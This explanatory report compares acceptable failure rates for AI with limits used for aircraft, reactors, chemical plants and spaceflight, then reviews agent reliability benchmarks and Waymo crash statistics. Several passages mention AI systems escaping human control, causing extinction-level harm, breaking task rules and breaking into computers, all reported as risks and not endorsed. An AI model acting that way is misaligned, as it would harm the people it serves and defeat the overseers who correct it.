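# How much failure to accept from increasingly capable AI systems, and whether a single serious failure is tolerable

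## What does it mean for a failure rate to be acceptable?

An acceptable failure rate is how often people are willing to let a technology fail in return for its benefits. Engineers specify such rates for aircraft and nuclear reactors. Drivers accept one implicitly when they keep driving despite knowing that cars kill people. With artificial intelligence (AI), the stakes range unusually widely, from a chatbot that garbles a recipe to an agent (an AI system that takes actions over many steps rather than only answering questions) with access to a company's servers. How often may such systems fail, and does the answer change once they are capable enough to do irreversible damage?

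A failure here means any occasion on which a system does something it should not or doesn't do its job. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity*, collected examples going back to 1959. These range from a voice assistant that heard "call me an ambulance" and began addressing its user as Ambulance, to a factory robot that grabbed and killed a man. They drew a general rule from the examples: "An AI designed to do X will eventually fail to do X." They partly concede that this sounds trivial, but it implies that a failure rate of zero is impossible, so the argument has to be about how often systems may fail and how badly.

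### Rates and their units

A failure rate is how often a system does something it should not, per unit, such as a request, task, hour or year. The number is meaningless without the unit. Even one failure per million requests amounts to a thousand failures a day if the system answers a billion requests a day.

That volume is realistic. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports 2,627 million messages a day on the chatbot's consumer plans in June 2025, up from 451 million a year earlier. At one failure per million messages, daily failures would have risen from about 450 to about 2,600 with no change in the model's reliability. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has since passed a billion active users, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026), so message volume has presumably grown too.

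A failure that a single user will probably never see can still happen often across a whole service. Chatterji and colleagues report that in July 2025, 700 million people were sending ChatGPT 18 billion messages a week, or about 26 each. At that pace, an average user would meet a one-in-a-million failure roughly once in 750 years, while OpenAI would see one every half minute or so. The individual rate is what a user needs when deciding whether to trust the next answer, but a regulator or a company's safety team needs to know how often failures happen across all users.

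An agent's failure rate can also be misread if it isn't clear whether the rate is per step or per task. If an agent fails once in a million steps and a task takes a thousand steps, about one task in a thousand contains a failure, assuming failures are independent. A customer who mistakes the developer's per-step rate for a per-task rate will therefore underestimate the share of tasks with failures by a factor of a thousand.

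Heavy industry mostly avoids this confusion by fixing the time interval in advance, typically at one year. MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, written by a former ExxonMobil risk assessor for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explains this practice and warns that counts can miss hidden failures. A driver notices a flat tyre within seconds, but a flat spare can stay hidden until someone needs it. AI systems produce plenty of hidden failures, such as a wrong figure in a report that nobody checks, so a failure rate based on complaints or detected errors is a minimum.

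### From failures to harm

Severity is how much harm a failure does, in deaths, money or lasting damage. *AI Harmonics* (2025), a framework for assessing AI risk, counts harm to individuals, organisations, society and the environment, whether it comes from malfunction, misuse or unintended consequences. These harms are hard to measure on a single scale. Refineries usually price shutdowns and repairs in money but sort injuries into classes such as first aid, hospitalisation, long-term disability and death, according to the engineer writing for MIRI.

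Multiplying the pieces together gives expected harm:

expected harm = failure rate × number of uses × severity

If a system can fail in several ways, its expected harm is the sum of each failure's rate multiplied by its severity. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for monitoring AI systems continuously, similarly defines AI risk as the expected magnitude of harm from a system's behaviour. On that definition, a model's risk depends partly on where it is used. A language model may make mistakes equally often when answering pub-quiz questions and when running the pumps at a waterworks, but its mistakes at the waterworks could do far more harm.

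Expected harm, the failure rate multiplied by the severity of each failure, is the natural starting point for comparing failure rates, but it doesn't distinguish frequent small losses from rare large ones. Suppose two companies each run a system that handles a billion requests a day. One system fails once per million requests, at a cost of $100 each time. The other fails once per trillion requests, at a cost of $100 million. Both have an expected harm of $100,000 a day, so they look equally safe by that measure alone. The first company can refund its customers and treat the losses as a running cost. The second will go nearly three years between failures, on average, and then face a loss that may bankrupt it.

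### What safeguards leave and what a system adds

Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. The difference between the risk before safeguards and the residual risk is how much the safeguards reduced it, or at least how much their designers think they did.

*Acceptable Misalignment* (Van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026) illustrates residual risk with a playground. A designer can lower the climbing frame, soften the ground and round off the edges, but some children will still fall. Judging whether the remaining falls are acceptable requires knowing how often they happen, how bad the worst ones are, which children are most exposed and whether any reasonable precaution is missing. Even after the designer has taken every available precaution, the remaining risk may still be too high.

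Under the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, organisations should compare residual risk with a stated risk tolerance, meaning the greatest risk they are willing to bear in return for a benefit. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to judge the residual risk acceptable. Van Lier and colleagues point out that neither text defines "acceptable". The Act's lowest tier does hint at its drafters' thinking. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) explains that systems in this tier are exempt from mandatory requirements because any risks they pose are already considered acceptable given their potential benefits.

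Marginal risk is the risk a system adds beyond a chosen baseline, such as what other available systems already make possible. If a new model explains how to pick a lock, but any search engine turns up the same instructions, the model adds almost no risk, even if the transcript looks alarming. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies this reasoning to models whose parameters anyone can download, and treats the added risk as minimal when such a model only repeats capabilities that are cheap and easy to get elsewhere. Marginal risk has to be stated in absolute terms, because the same percentage increase does more harm when the baseline is higher. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that heart attacks kill so many more people than sharks do that a 5% rise in heart attack deaths would be a far greater loss than a 5% rise in shark deaths.

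Whether a failure rate is acceptable then depends on the baseline, and developers have not settled on one. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) lists comparisons with human performance, earlier states of the world, a company's own previous model and competitors' models. It warns of a "boiling frog" effect, in which each comparison looks harmless while the total risk climbs. If each release may add a tenth to the risk of the one before it, ten releases can multiply the risk by about 2.6, even though each passed its test. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) raises the same objection to using existing models as the baseline. In scenarios where people lose control of an AI system, the marginal risk is the whole risk. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) notes that these scenarios have no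 baseline, since without the system there would be nothing to lose control of.

### A judgement about a trade

We can't decide what to accept from these quantities alone, however well we measure them. In the 1980s, a planning inquiry into a new reactor asked Britain's industrial safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, to publish the levels of risk it considered tolerable. The regulator's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988) begins by distinguishing tolerable risks from acceptable ones. People tolerate a risk when they live with it for some benefit, trusting that someone is controlling it properly and will reduce it further where possible. An acceptable risk is one that people will take more or less as it is. By these definitions, autocorrect errors are acceptable, while road deaths are only tolerated.

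Whether a failure rate is acceptable or tolerable depends partly on the benefit that comes with it. The Health and Safety Executive observed that a woman who wants a child will not change her mind on learning that pregnancy carries a chance of death on the order of 1 in 10,000. The same chance of death from a new brand of shampoo would get it withdrawn from sale. No single failure rate can therefore be right for all uses of AI, even when the failures would be equally severe. A system that helps doctors find tumours can be allowed a higher failure rate than one that generates advertising copy.

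People tolerate far higher risks when they are chosen than when others impose them. Someone who climbs rocks alone for five hours every weekend runs a risk of death of about 1 in 100 a year, by the Health and Safety Executive's figures, and society allows it. People also care about who bears the risk and who benefits, because these are often different people. A dam, for example, endangers those who live below it and supplies those who live further away. Risk can also shift over time, so that a later generation bears more of it. Similarly, an AI developer earns revenue and a user gets help, while a stranger who loses savings to a fraud that the system made easier never agreed to the risk.

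Van Lier and colleagues, following the philosopher Behnam Taebi, argue that wide use, even by a billion people, does not settle whether a technology's risk is ethically acceptable, because people may put up with it when they lack information or have no realistic alternative. They would also ask who has the power to accept a risk on behalf of others, and whether those who are harmed can get redress. The British regulator reached a similar view on more practical grounds. It held that experts owe the public the best technical advice available, but that the final judgement is not theirs alone, because other people have to bear the risk.

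### Harm that people can undo and harm they cannot

Whether a failure is acceptable also depends on whether its effects can be reversed. Teaching material from the Open University lists reversible consequences among the features that make a risk easier to accept. Van Lier and colleagues go further, arguing that a fairly frequent failure may be tolerable if its effects stay contained and are easy to repair, but that a low probability does not by itself make a catastrophic or irreversible harm acceptable.

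Most AI failures so far have been repairable, or could at least be partly compensated for with money. A user corrects a wrong date, a bank refunds a mistaken charge, or an engineer restores deleted files from a backup. A failure rate is a useful way to judge whether failures like these are acceptable, because the losses average out over many uses and people learn something from each failure about preventing the next.

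A catastrophic failure is one that kills very many people or does damage on a national or global scale. Writers and governments draw the line at different numbers of deaths or dollars, so any quoted probability of catastrophe depends on the cut-off used. Compensation begins to fail at this scale, because no payment can make good the loss to the dead and the company responsible may not have enough money to pay the survivors. A society can still survive a catastrophe and learn from it. After a wave overtopped a dam in northern Italy in 1963 and killed more than 2,000 people, investigators could still work out why, and engineers could build later dams differently.

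An irrecoverable failure is one after which people can no longer change course, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of control over AI systems. Irreversible harm is a broader category that includes a single death, after which other people can still address its cause. A permanent loss of control would be irrecoverable even if it began quietly, without mass death.

An irrecoverable failure can happen only once, so a long-run average of such failures per century is meaningless. A rate can still give the chance that the failure happens within some period. If the chance is a constant p each year, the chance that it happens within n years is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A risk of 1 in 1,000 a year therefore comes to about 9.5% over a century. Air crashes have become rarer as people learned from earlier ones, but nobody would be in a position to observe an irrecoverable failure and fix its cause, so this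 risk cannot fall in the same way.

Yampolskiy and Spellchecker based their question on this difference. When a cybersecurity system fails, they wrote, the damage is "unpleasant but tolerable in most cases". Someone loses money, privacy or perhaps their life, but the defenders get another chance. They viewed failures of narrow AI, which handles one kind of task, the same way. In their view, a superintelligent system, one far more capable than people across the board, is fundamentally different because a single failure could be final. If they are right, a failure rate that is sensible for cybersecurity or narrow AI may be indefensible for superintelligence.

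This leads to three disputes. The first is how dangerous present systems are, since the general-purpose models now in use are hardly narrow and the comparison with ordinary cybersecurity may make them look safer than they are. The second is whether the claim about superintelligence is true, or whether even a very capable system would fail in ways that left time to notice and respond. The third is how the permitted failure rate should change between present systems and superintelligence. It could fall gradually as capability grows, drop sharply at some threshold, or go all the way to zero, which Yampolskiy and Spellchecker themselves think no security system can achieve.

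## How much failure do other dangerous technologies allow?

Regulators have spent decades deciding how often aircraft, reactors and chemical plants may fail. Limits for dangerous technologies range from one failure per billion flight hours for an airliner's most dangerous faults to one lost crew in about 30 missions for the next Moon landings. Much of the difference depends on how many people a failure could kill and whether they chose the risk.

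### Aircraft

US regulations require any catastrophic failure of a large aircraft's systems to be "extremely improbable". The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) translates this into numbers in its guidance for manufacturers, *System Design and Analysis* (2024). The FAA classes a failure as catastrophic if it would cause as few as two deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Less severe failures are allowed to happen more often.

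| Severity | Typical harm | Limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Some discomfort, slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Possible injuries, significantly more work for the crew | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths | About 1 in 1 billion |

British regulators derived the one-in-a-billion figure from their work on Concorde in the 1960s. They took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They concluded that the systems on a new aircraft should cause less than one severe accident per 10 million flight hours. Checking that total meant analysing every hazard together, which proved impractical, so the regulators assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 possible catastrophic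 failure conditions and allowed each an equal share of the total, which is one per billion flight hours.

The limit therefore applies to each failure condition, not to the whole aircraft. Suppose 1,000 airliners of one model each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years. That is 90 million hours, so a failure condition at the limit has about a 9% chance of occurring in that time. If all 100 conditions were at the limit, there would be about nine catastrophic failures across the fleet on average. The FAA cautions that its figures are not targets for the accident rate. It has kept them because aircraft designed with these figures and the FAA's other rules have proved acceptably safe in service.

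The most important of those other rules is that no single failure may be catastrophic, however unlikely it is, so designers must assume that any one part will fail during a flight and provide for it. Backups can achieve very low failure rates. Two systems that each fail once in 100,000 hours will both fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours, if their failures are independent. But a fire or a shared design error can disable both at once, so manufacturers must check that the systems really are independent. The FAA won't accept even a calculated rate of one in a billion if experience shows that the failure can happen.

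### The risk matrix

The FAA's limits amount to a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other. Assessors round each hazard's likelihood to the nearest power of ten and place the hazard in a box, whose colour shows how urgently the company must act. According to the former ExxonMobil engineer writing for MIRI, competent US oil and gas companies treat hazards in the orange and red boxes as unacceptable. They may tolerate an orange hazard while they schedule repairs, but they may have to shut down the plant if they can't reduce a red one, even temporarily.

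The highest risk these companies routinely accept from a single source is very roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of killing one person. The engineer notes that this is about the average American's yearly risk of dying in a car crash.

A matrix can make a plant look safer than it is, because assessors judge each hazard separately. Ten hazards that each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing someone in a year add up to about 1 in 1,000, even if each one sits in an acceptable box. The regulators who worked on Concorde avoided this by starting with a total risk and dividing it among the hazards. For accidents that could kill tens, hundreds or thousands of people, oil and gas assessors extend the matrix and carry out much longer studies, with several layers of protection. According to the engineer, mature industries don't begin an operation if they can't establish its safety with enough confidence.

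### Nuclear reactors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set safety goals in 1986 that limit the risk to people who live near a reactor. Under these goals, as set out in a 2000 NRC staff paper, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to a neighbour's risk of prompt death from other accidents, and running the plant should add no more than 0.1% to the local risk of dying from cancer. Kadak's (2008) lecture notes for nuclear engineering students give these goals as yearly risks of 1 in 2 million for prompt death within a mile of the site and 1 in 500,000 for death from cancer within ten miles.

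Engineers can't easily design a reactor part to meet a goal about cancer among the neighbours, so they work with limits on how often reactor accidents happen. The usual US figures are one core-damage accident, in which the fuel is badly damaged, per 10,000 reactor-years, and one large early release of radioactivity per 100,000 reactor-years. A reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year, so a country with 100 reactors at the core-damage limit should expect one such accident a century. EPRI, the power industry's research institute, reports significant margins between these limits and the health goals, so a reactor could reach the limit for large releases and still pose less risk to its neighbours than the goals allow.

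Some countries set stricter limits. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Uncertainty and Risk* (Zamalloa-Chion, 2025), which collects limits from many industries, lists France's as one core-damage accident per 100,000 reactor-years and one large release per 10 million. It is unclear whether anyone can verify such low rates, and the NRC has advised caution about core-damage estimates below one in 100,000 reactor-years.

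The US figures have had less legal force than their precision suggests. *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, Behrens and Özcan's comparison of AI with four other industries, says US operators must show they meet the limits on core damage and large releases. But the NRC's staff paper notes that the 1986 policy was not a regulation. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024) explains that for decades such figures informed the regulator's decisions but were not a formal requirement.

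That changed for some new reactors in 2026, when the NRC completed a licensing framework called Part 53, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule*. Applicants must now use an overall measure of risk, but they propose the measure and the target themselves, according to Mondaq's *Navigating Nuclear*. Some limits remain fixed. In the accidents that a reactor must be designed to withstand, someone who spends two hours at the edge of the site may receive a radiation dose of at most 25 rem, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026).

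### Britain's yearly limits and ALARP

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) limits the risk to each person from industrial work. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), it treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 as unacceptable for almost any group of workers. For members of the public who have a risk imposed on them, the limit is 1 in 10,000. Above these levels, HSE rules out an activity whatever its benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to keep it. Below 1 in a million, it considers the risk broadly acceptable and usually asks for nothing more. HSE points out that a person's background risk of death, averaged over a lifetime, is about 1 in 100 a year, so an extra 1 in a million adds very little.

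Between these levels, a company may run a risk only if it has made that risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). It must keep adding precautions until the next one would cost grossly more than its benefit is worth. Suppose 200 people work at a plant where each has a 1 in 20,000 chance of dying in a given year, and a new alarm would halve that risk. Over 20 years, the alarm would prevent 0.1 deaths on average. If preventing a death is worth £2 million, the alarm's benefit is £200,000. At a price of £300,000, the alarm would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but the company would probably still have to buy it under ALARP because the cost is not grossly more than the benefit.

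In this system, ALARP usually restricts risk more than the upper limits do. HSE admits that these limits "rarely bite", since most industries do far better. In 1999/2000, the yearly risk of death in construction was 1 in 21,438. If the limit of 1 in 1,000 had been the only rule, construction could have become 21 times as deadly without breaking it.

HSE also accepts that people may reject some risks outright because the consequences are "too extreme, however small the likelihood". Britain has banned a few substances and processes because nobody could find precautions they trusted. In 1967, for example, it banned the manufacture and use of 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen. The substance readily turns to vapour, which makes it very hard to keep workers from breathing it in.

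### Accidents that kill many people at once

A limit on each person's risk does not limit how many people might die together. A chemical works could pose a tiny risk to each of its neighbours and still be able to kill hundreds of them in one accident. HSE therefore has a separate limit for a single major industrial site, where the chance of an accident that kills 50 or more people should be no more than 1 in 5,000 a year.

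Regulators show such limits on an F–N curve, which plots how often accidents kill N or more people. They draw a limit line, and a site fails if its curve rises above that line. Both axes normally use logarithmic scales, so the line's slope determines how much rarer a larger accident has to be.

Two possible lines pass through HSE's limit on a graph with logarithmic axes. With a slope of −1, the permitted yearly frequency is F = 0.01/N, where N is the number of deaths, so an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer. With a slope of −2, the limit is F = 0.5/N², and an accident that kills ten times as many people must be 100 times rarer. For example, three sites might each be capable of only one kind of accident, which would kill 50 people at the first site, 500 at the second and 5,000 at the third.

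| Deaths in the accident | Limit per year, slope −1 | Expected deaths per year | Limit per year, slope −2 | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 | 0.01 | 1 in 5,000 | 0.01 |
| 500 | 1 in 50,000 | 0.01 | 1 in 500,000 | 0.001 |
| 5,000 | 1 in 500,000 | 0.01 | 1 in 50 million | 0.0001 |

The slope of −1 holds expected deaths constant, as Zamalloa-Chion notes of the US guidelines for dams. The steeper line allows the most dangerous site only a hundredth of the expected deaths that it allows the least dangerous one. That suits people who think one accident with 5,000 deaths is worse than 100 accidents with 50 deaths each, perhaps because the larger accident would overwhelm hospitals and wipe out a town. But the steeper line can draw money towards very rare disasters and away from smaller accidents that kill more people in total.

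### Where the numbers come from

HSE's limit of 1 in 5,000 came from a political decision about one place. Canvey Island, on the Thames, had a cluster of hazardous industrial sites near people's homes. Parliament discussed reports on the danger, and ministers decided that, after improvements, the risk was just tolerable. HSE then turned that judgement into a general criterion. Public feeling can also make rules stricter than they would be if based on the accident record alone. Britain began licensing adventure centres after four young people died on a canoeing trip in 1993, even though the historical risk of death was low.

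In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the American engineer Chauncey Starr compared the death rates of various activities with estimates of their benefits, reasoning that people's behavior reveals which risks they accept. He concluded that people accept roughly 1,000 times more risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, than from those imposed on them, such as electricity generation. He also estimated that the risk people accept rises with about the cube of the benefit, so they would accept about eight times the risk for twice the benefit.

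Limits for spaceflight show a similar gap between chosen and imposed risks. NASA's contracts with Boeing and SpaceX for flights to the International Space Station allow a 1 in 270 chance per mission that one or more crew members will die or be permanently disabled. According to Zamalloa-Chion, US launch rules limit the risk to any one member of the public to 1 in a million per launch. The limits therefore allow an astronaut to face about 3,700 times as much risk as a bystander.

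Even within NASA, there was disagreement about the limit for astronauts. *NASA Commercial Crew Program* (2018), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that different parts of the agency planned to use 1 in 150, 1 in 200 and 1 in 270. They also disagreed about which model of orbital debris to use and whether to count inspections in orbit as a safeguard, so the same spacecraft could pass one test and fail another. The programme's manager told the auditors that the figure works best as a design tool, and Boeing and SpaceX both added shielding to improve their results. According to a GAO follow-up, NASA later documented that both companies had met the 1 in 270 requirement.

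NASA accepts much more risk on harder missions. For the first two Artemis Moon landings, its maximum acceptable risk of losing the crew is about 1 in 30 from launch to splashdown, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA inspector general assesses agency's management of moon lander risk*. The same article gives the space shuttle's actual risk as 1 in 70 and Apollo's as 1 in 10.

Astronauts know the odds and volunteer, but it is much less clear that people have consented to the everyday risks from which Starr drew his conclusions. Someone with no bus service, for example, has to drive to work. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues raised this objection in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), arguing that past behaviour is a poor guide to what people want and that standards based on it would preserve existing arrangements whether or not people liked them.

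Fischhoff and colleagues instead asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, a US civic organisation, to rate the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies and judge how safe each should be. The participants considered most of the existing risks too high. They agreed with Starr that greater benefits justify greater risks. They also allowed more risk when people chose it, but familiarity, control and understanding of the danger mattered too. Members of one organisation may not represent the public, and nobody had to pay for the extra safety they wanted. Even so, the survey undermines any argument that a risk must be acceptable because people already live with it.

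### What carries over to AI

Much of how these limits work would suit AI. Developers could set stricter limits for more severe failures and for risks to people who never chose to use the system. They could also follow the FAA's rule on single failures, so that no single mistaken command from an AI agent could erase a hospital's records. A second copy of the same model would be a weak safeguard, because both copies could make the same mistake, just as two aircraft systems can share a design error.

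HSE's planning advice also suggests that risk limits should be stricter where avoiding the risk costs less. HSE advises against most new housing near chemical plants if a resident's yearly risk of death would exceed 10 in a million, a tenth of its general limit for the public. Refusing permission for unbuilt houses costs relatively little. Similarly, holding back an unreleased model costs a developer far less than withdrawing one that thousands of businesses rely on.

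AI also differs in who sets the limits. Behrens and Özcan found that in nuclear power, aviation, food and medicine, governments commonly decide how much risk is acceptable and companies must show that their products are safe enough. AI companies mainly govern themselves. Part 53 narrows this difference a little by letting reactor companies propose their own targets, but the NRC can still refuse them a licence.

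Numerical failure limits from other technologies transfer badly to AI. Aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion is strict because it applies to each flight hour. At ChatGPT's mid-2025 volume, the same rate per message would have meant two or three catastrophes every day.

A bigger obstacle is the lack of an accident record. The Concorde calculation started from an estimate of how often aircraft crashed. Safety rules in other industries often followed disasters. Behrens and Özcan recount that the United States introduced safety guidelines for federally owned dams in 1978, after several major failures, including the Teton Dam's collapse in 1976. AI developers have plenty of data on everyday errors but no series of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a rate.

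Engineers in older industries can also work backwards from a crash or a melted core to the combinations of broken parts that could cause it, then calculate how likely each combination is. But years of experience with reactors revealed failures that earlier analysts had not properly recognised, including one involving the seals on coolant pumps, according to the NRC. A large AI model is even harder to analyse this way, because its behaviour comes from training and not from parts with known failure rates. Aircraft manufacturers face a milder version of this problem with complex electronics and software, where they supplement probability calculations with strict checks on how they develop and verify the system.

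The third difference is the size of the worst case. A plane crash kills at most the people on board and some on the ground, but an AI system that escaped human control might threaten everyone. If a regulator extended the F–N line with a slope of −1 to eight billion deaths, the permitted frequency would be about 1 in 800 billion a year. HSE warns that its criterion may not be valid even for burst dams, so it can hardly determine what risk of human extinction to accept. Zamalloa-Chion thinks people are far too comfortable with high estimates of extinction risk, but also worries that regulators who demand tiny probabilities would be given fake ones.

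An engineer writing for MIRI placed AI on an industrial risk matrix, with human extinction as the worst credible outcome. For likelihood, the engineer used the median answer from a 2023 survey of AI experts, which was 5% or 10% depending on the wording of the question. The result is so far beyond the usual red boxes that the matrix needs extra rows and columns. The engineer thinks a mature industry facing such a risk would stop work immediately, and notes that the physicist Arthur Compton's limit for the risk of igniting the atmosphere was about 10,000 times lower than 5%.

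The engineer concedes that the comparison is rough. Experts disagree widely about the likelihood of extinction, and nobody has historical data to settle the question. This is a serious weakness, because a refinery bases its estimates on records of equipment failures, whereas the survey measured opinion. The result shows that many AI experts estimate a risk no refinery would accept, but not that the risk is that high.

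The comparison is also inexact because the survey figure covers the whole field over an unspecified period, while a risk matrix normally covers one operation for one year. If a 5% risk is spread evenly over 50 years and ten developers, each developer's share is about 1 in 10,000 a year. Even that is roughly the highest chance of killing a single worker that an oil company routinely accepts, whereas the AI accident would kill everyone.

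The engineer also leaves out AI's benefits and the future people who might gain from it or never be born because of it. Under HSE's system, benefits can justify a risk only if it is below the upper limit. A 5% risk of extinction over 50 years gives each person a risk of about 1 in 1,000 a year, ten times HSE's limit for members of the public. Someone who puts the 50-year risk at 0.1% would get 1 in 50,000 a year, which is low enough that benefits could justify it. The F–N line would still rule it out by a factor of about 16 million if it were extended to cover extinction.

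## How often do AI systems fail now?

In recent tests, AI agents often failed at tasks they had solved on another attempt. Waymo's driverless cars have had less than one injury crash per million miles. Serious misconduct, such as breaking into a stranger's computer, appears far less often in developers' records. Its rate is also the hardest to state, because it can change more than a thousandfold depending on which occasions are counted.

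### Errors on everyday tasks

Developers usually report accuracy, the share of a benchmark's tasks that a model completes. Suppose two agents both score 50%. One solves the same half of the tasks every time, and the other solves each task on half of its attempts. An owner can learn which jobs to give the first agent, but has to check everything the second one does.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) presents twelve measures of aspects of an agent's performance that accuracy doesn't capture. Some measure consistency, or whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task. Others measure how well it handles reworded instructions or faulty tools, and whether its stated confidence matches how often it succeeds. The rest cover how often it breaks rules and how much harm that could do.

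The score for consistency of results is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of an agent's attempts at a task that succeed. An agent scores 1 on a task if it always succeeds, 0 if it succeeds half the time, and only 0.36 if it succeeds in four of five attempts.

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve web research and handling files. In τ-bench, the model acts as an airline customer service agent and can issue refunds or change bookings. Each model attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed the format of the tools and made the tools fail at random with a probability of 20%.

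Reliability has improved more slowly than capability on these measures. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose substantially, but the overall reliability score improved only moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often failed at it on another attempt. Most coped well with broken tools, but many had trouble when the same request was worded differently.

The newer models' confidence matched their overall success rate more closely, but on GAIA it was no better at distinguishing their right answers from their wrong ones. For example, if a model gives 80% confidence for every answer and gets 80% of them right, its confidence is perfectly accurate overall but doesn't help a user decide which answers to check.

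Newer models also broke the rules of the airline task less often. Their most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. Rabanser and colleagues kept safety out of the overall score because an average could make an agent look good even if it caused a catastrophe 1% of the time.

The consistency formula also gives a score of 1 to an agent that fails a task every time, so a weak model can score well by failing consistently. If a model improves from never solving a task to solving it half the time, its score drops from 1 to 0. This may partly explain why smaller models often matched or beat larger ones on consistency. The researchers attribute that result to larger models having more ways to approach a problem.

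Earlier researchers had found mistakes, such as wrong answer keys, in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. Accuracy rose significantly without the faulty tasks, which means that some of the apparent failures came from errors in the benchmark. Rabanser and colleagues also used only one agent set-up per benchmark and relied on a language model to judge rule-breaking.

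METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete at a given success rate. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would take. The forum user tdko relayed METR's estimates for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. The time horizon at 80% success was therefore less than a fifth as long as at 50%.

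Newer models can handle much longer tasks, so these lengths are out of date, but the gap between them shows how much a modestly higher reliability requirement can shorten the tasks a model can handle. Progress was also slower at the stricter standard. OpenAI's earlier model o3 had horizons of 1 hour 32 minutes at the 50% level and 20 minutes at the 80% level, so GPT-5's were about 49% and 25% longer, though one pair of models can't establish a trend. When METR (2026) recalculated the 50% horizons of 14 models with a new set of tasks, the results generally fell within the earlier margins of error.

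Figures from real work are rarer. OpenAI has measured how often its coding agents succeed at research tasks its staff give them. Success rates generally rose during 2026 at several levels of task difficulty, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

These rates depend on which tasks researchers choose to give the agents. OpenAI's staff gave agents longer and more complex tasks as the year went on, so the overall success rate could stay flat or fall even while the agents improved. Comparing tasks of similar difficulty reduces this problem, though tasks within a category may still have become harder.

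Researchers can tolerate far more failures than an airline can. An agent that fails to finish an experiment usually wastes some computing time, and a person can take over. An agent that failed as often at paying a company's suppliers, with nobody checking its work, would be useless.

### How errors compound

An agent has more chances to make an error on a longer task. If each step succeeds with probability p and errors are independent, the chance of completing n steps without an error is pⁿ. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right therefore has about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of completing 100 steps without an error.

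| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

An agent has to make about a tenth as many errors per step to do a task ten times as long with the same chance of success. So an improvement too small to notice in a single answer can greatly extend what an agent can do alone.

The calculation underestimates an agent's chance of success if the agent can notice and correct its mistakes. A programming agent can run its code, see an error message and try again. If it corrects nine mistakes out of ten, only 0.1% of its steps leave a lasting error, and its chance of finishing 100 steps correctly rises from 37% to about 90%. But correction only helps when the agent can undo the step, which is possible with a faulty line of code but not with a sent email.

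Errors may also cluster in particular tasks. In an extreme case, an agent gets every step wrong in one task out of 100 and makes no mistakes in the others. Its error rate is still 1% per step, but it completes 99% of its tasks. Clustering raises the success rate but makes failures more severe, because each failed task contains many errors. For example, an agent that misreads its instructions at the start may spend hours doing the wrong thing.

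GPT-5's time horizons give a rough check on the simple assumption that an AI is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task. If that were true, 50% success at 137 minutes would imply 80% success at about 44 minutes. METR's figure was 25 minutes, so GPT-5 failed at short tasks more often than a constant failure rate predicts. Presumably some of those tasks were too hard for it. A customer therefore can't work out an agent's reliability on a long job from its error rate per step alone, and needs to test it on whole jobs of the same kind.

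### Driverless cars

Waymo's driverless taxi is probably the best-measured AI system in wide public use. US rules require operators to report crashes, and Waymo also publishes its mileage. It reports driving 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It compares its crash rates with estimates for human drivers in the same places.

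| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

Over the whole distance, that comes to roughly 180 injury crashes, compared with about 1,020 for human drivers. The figures include crashes regardless of fault. The 95% reduction in the worst crashes is less certain than it looks because it is based on about three Waymo crashes, compared with an expected 58.

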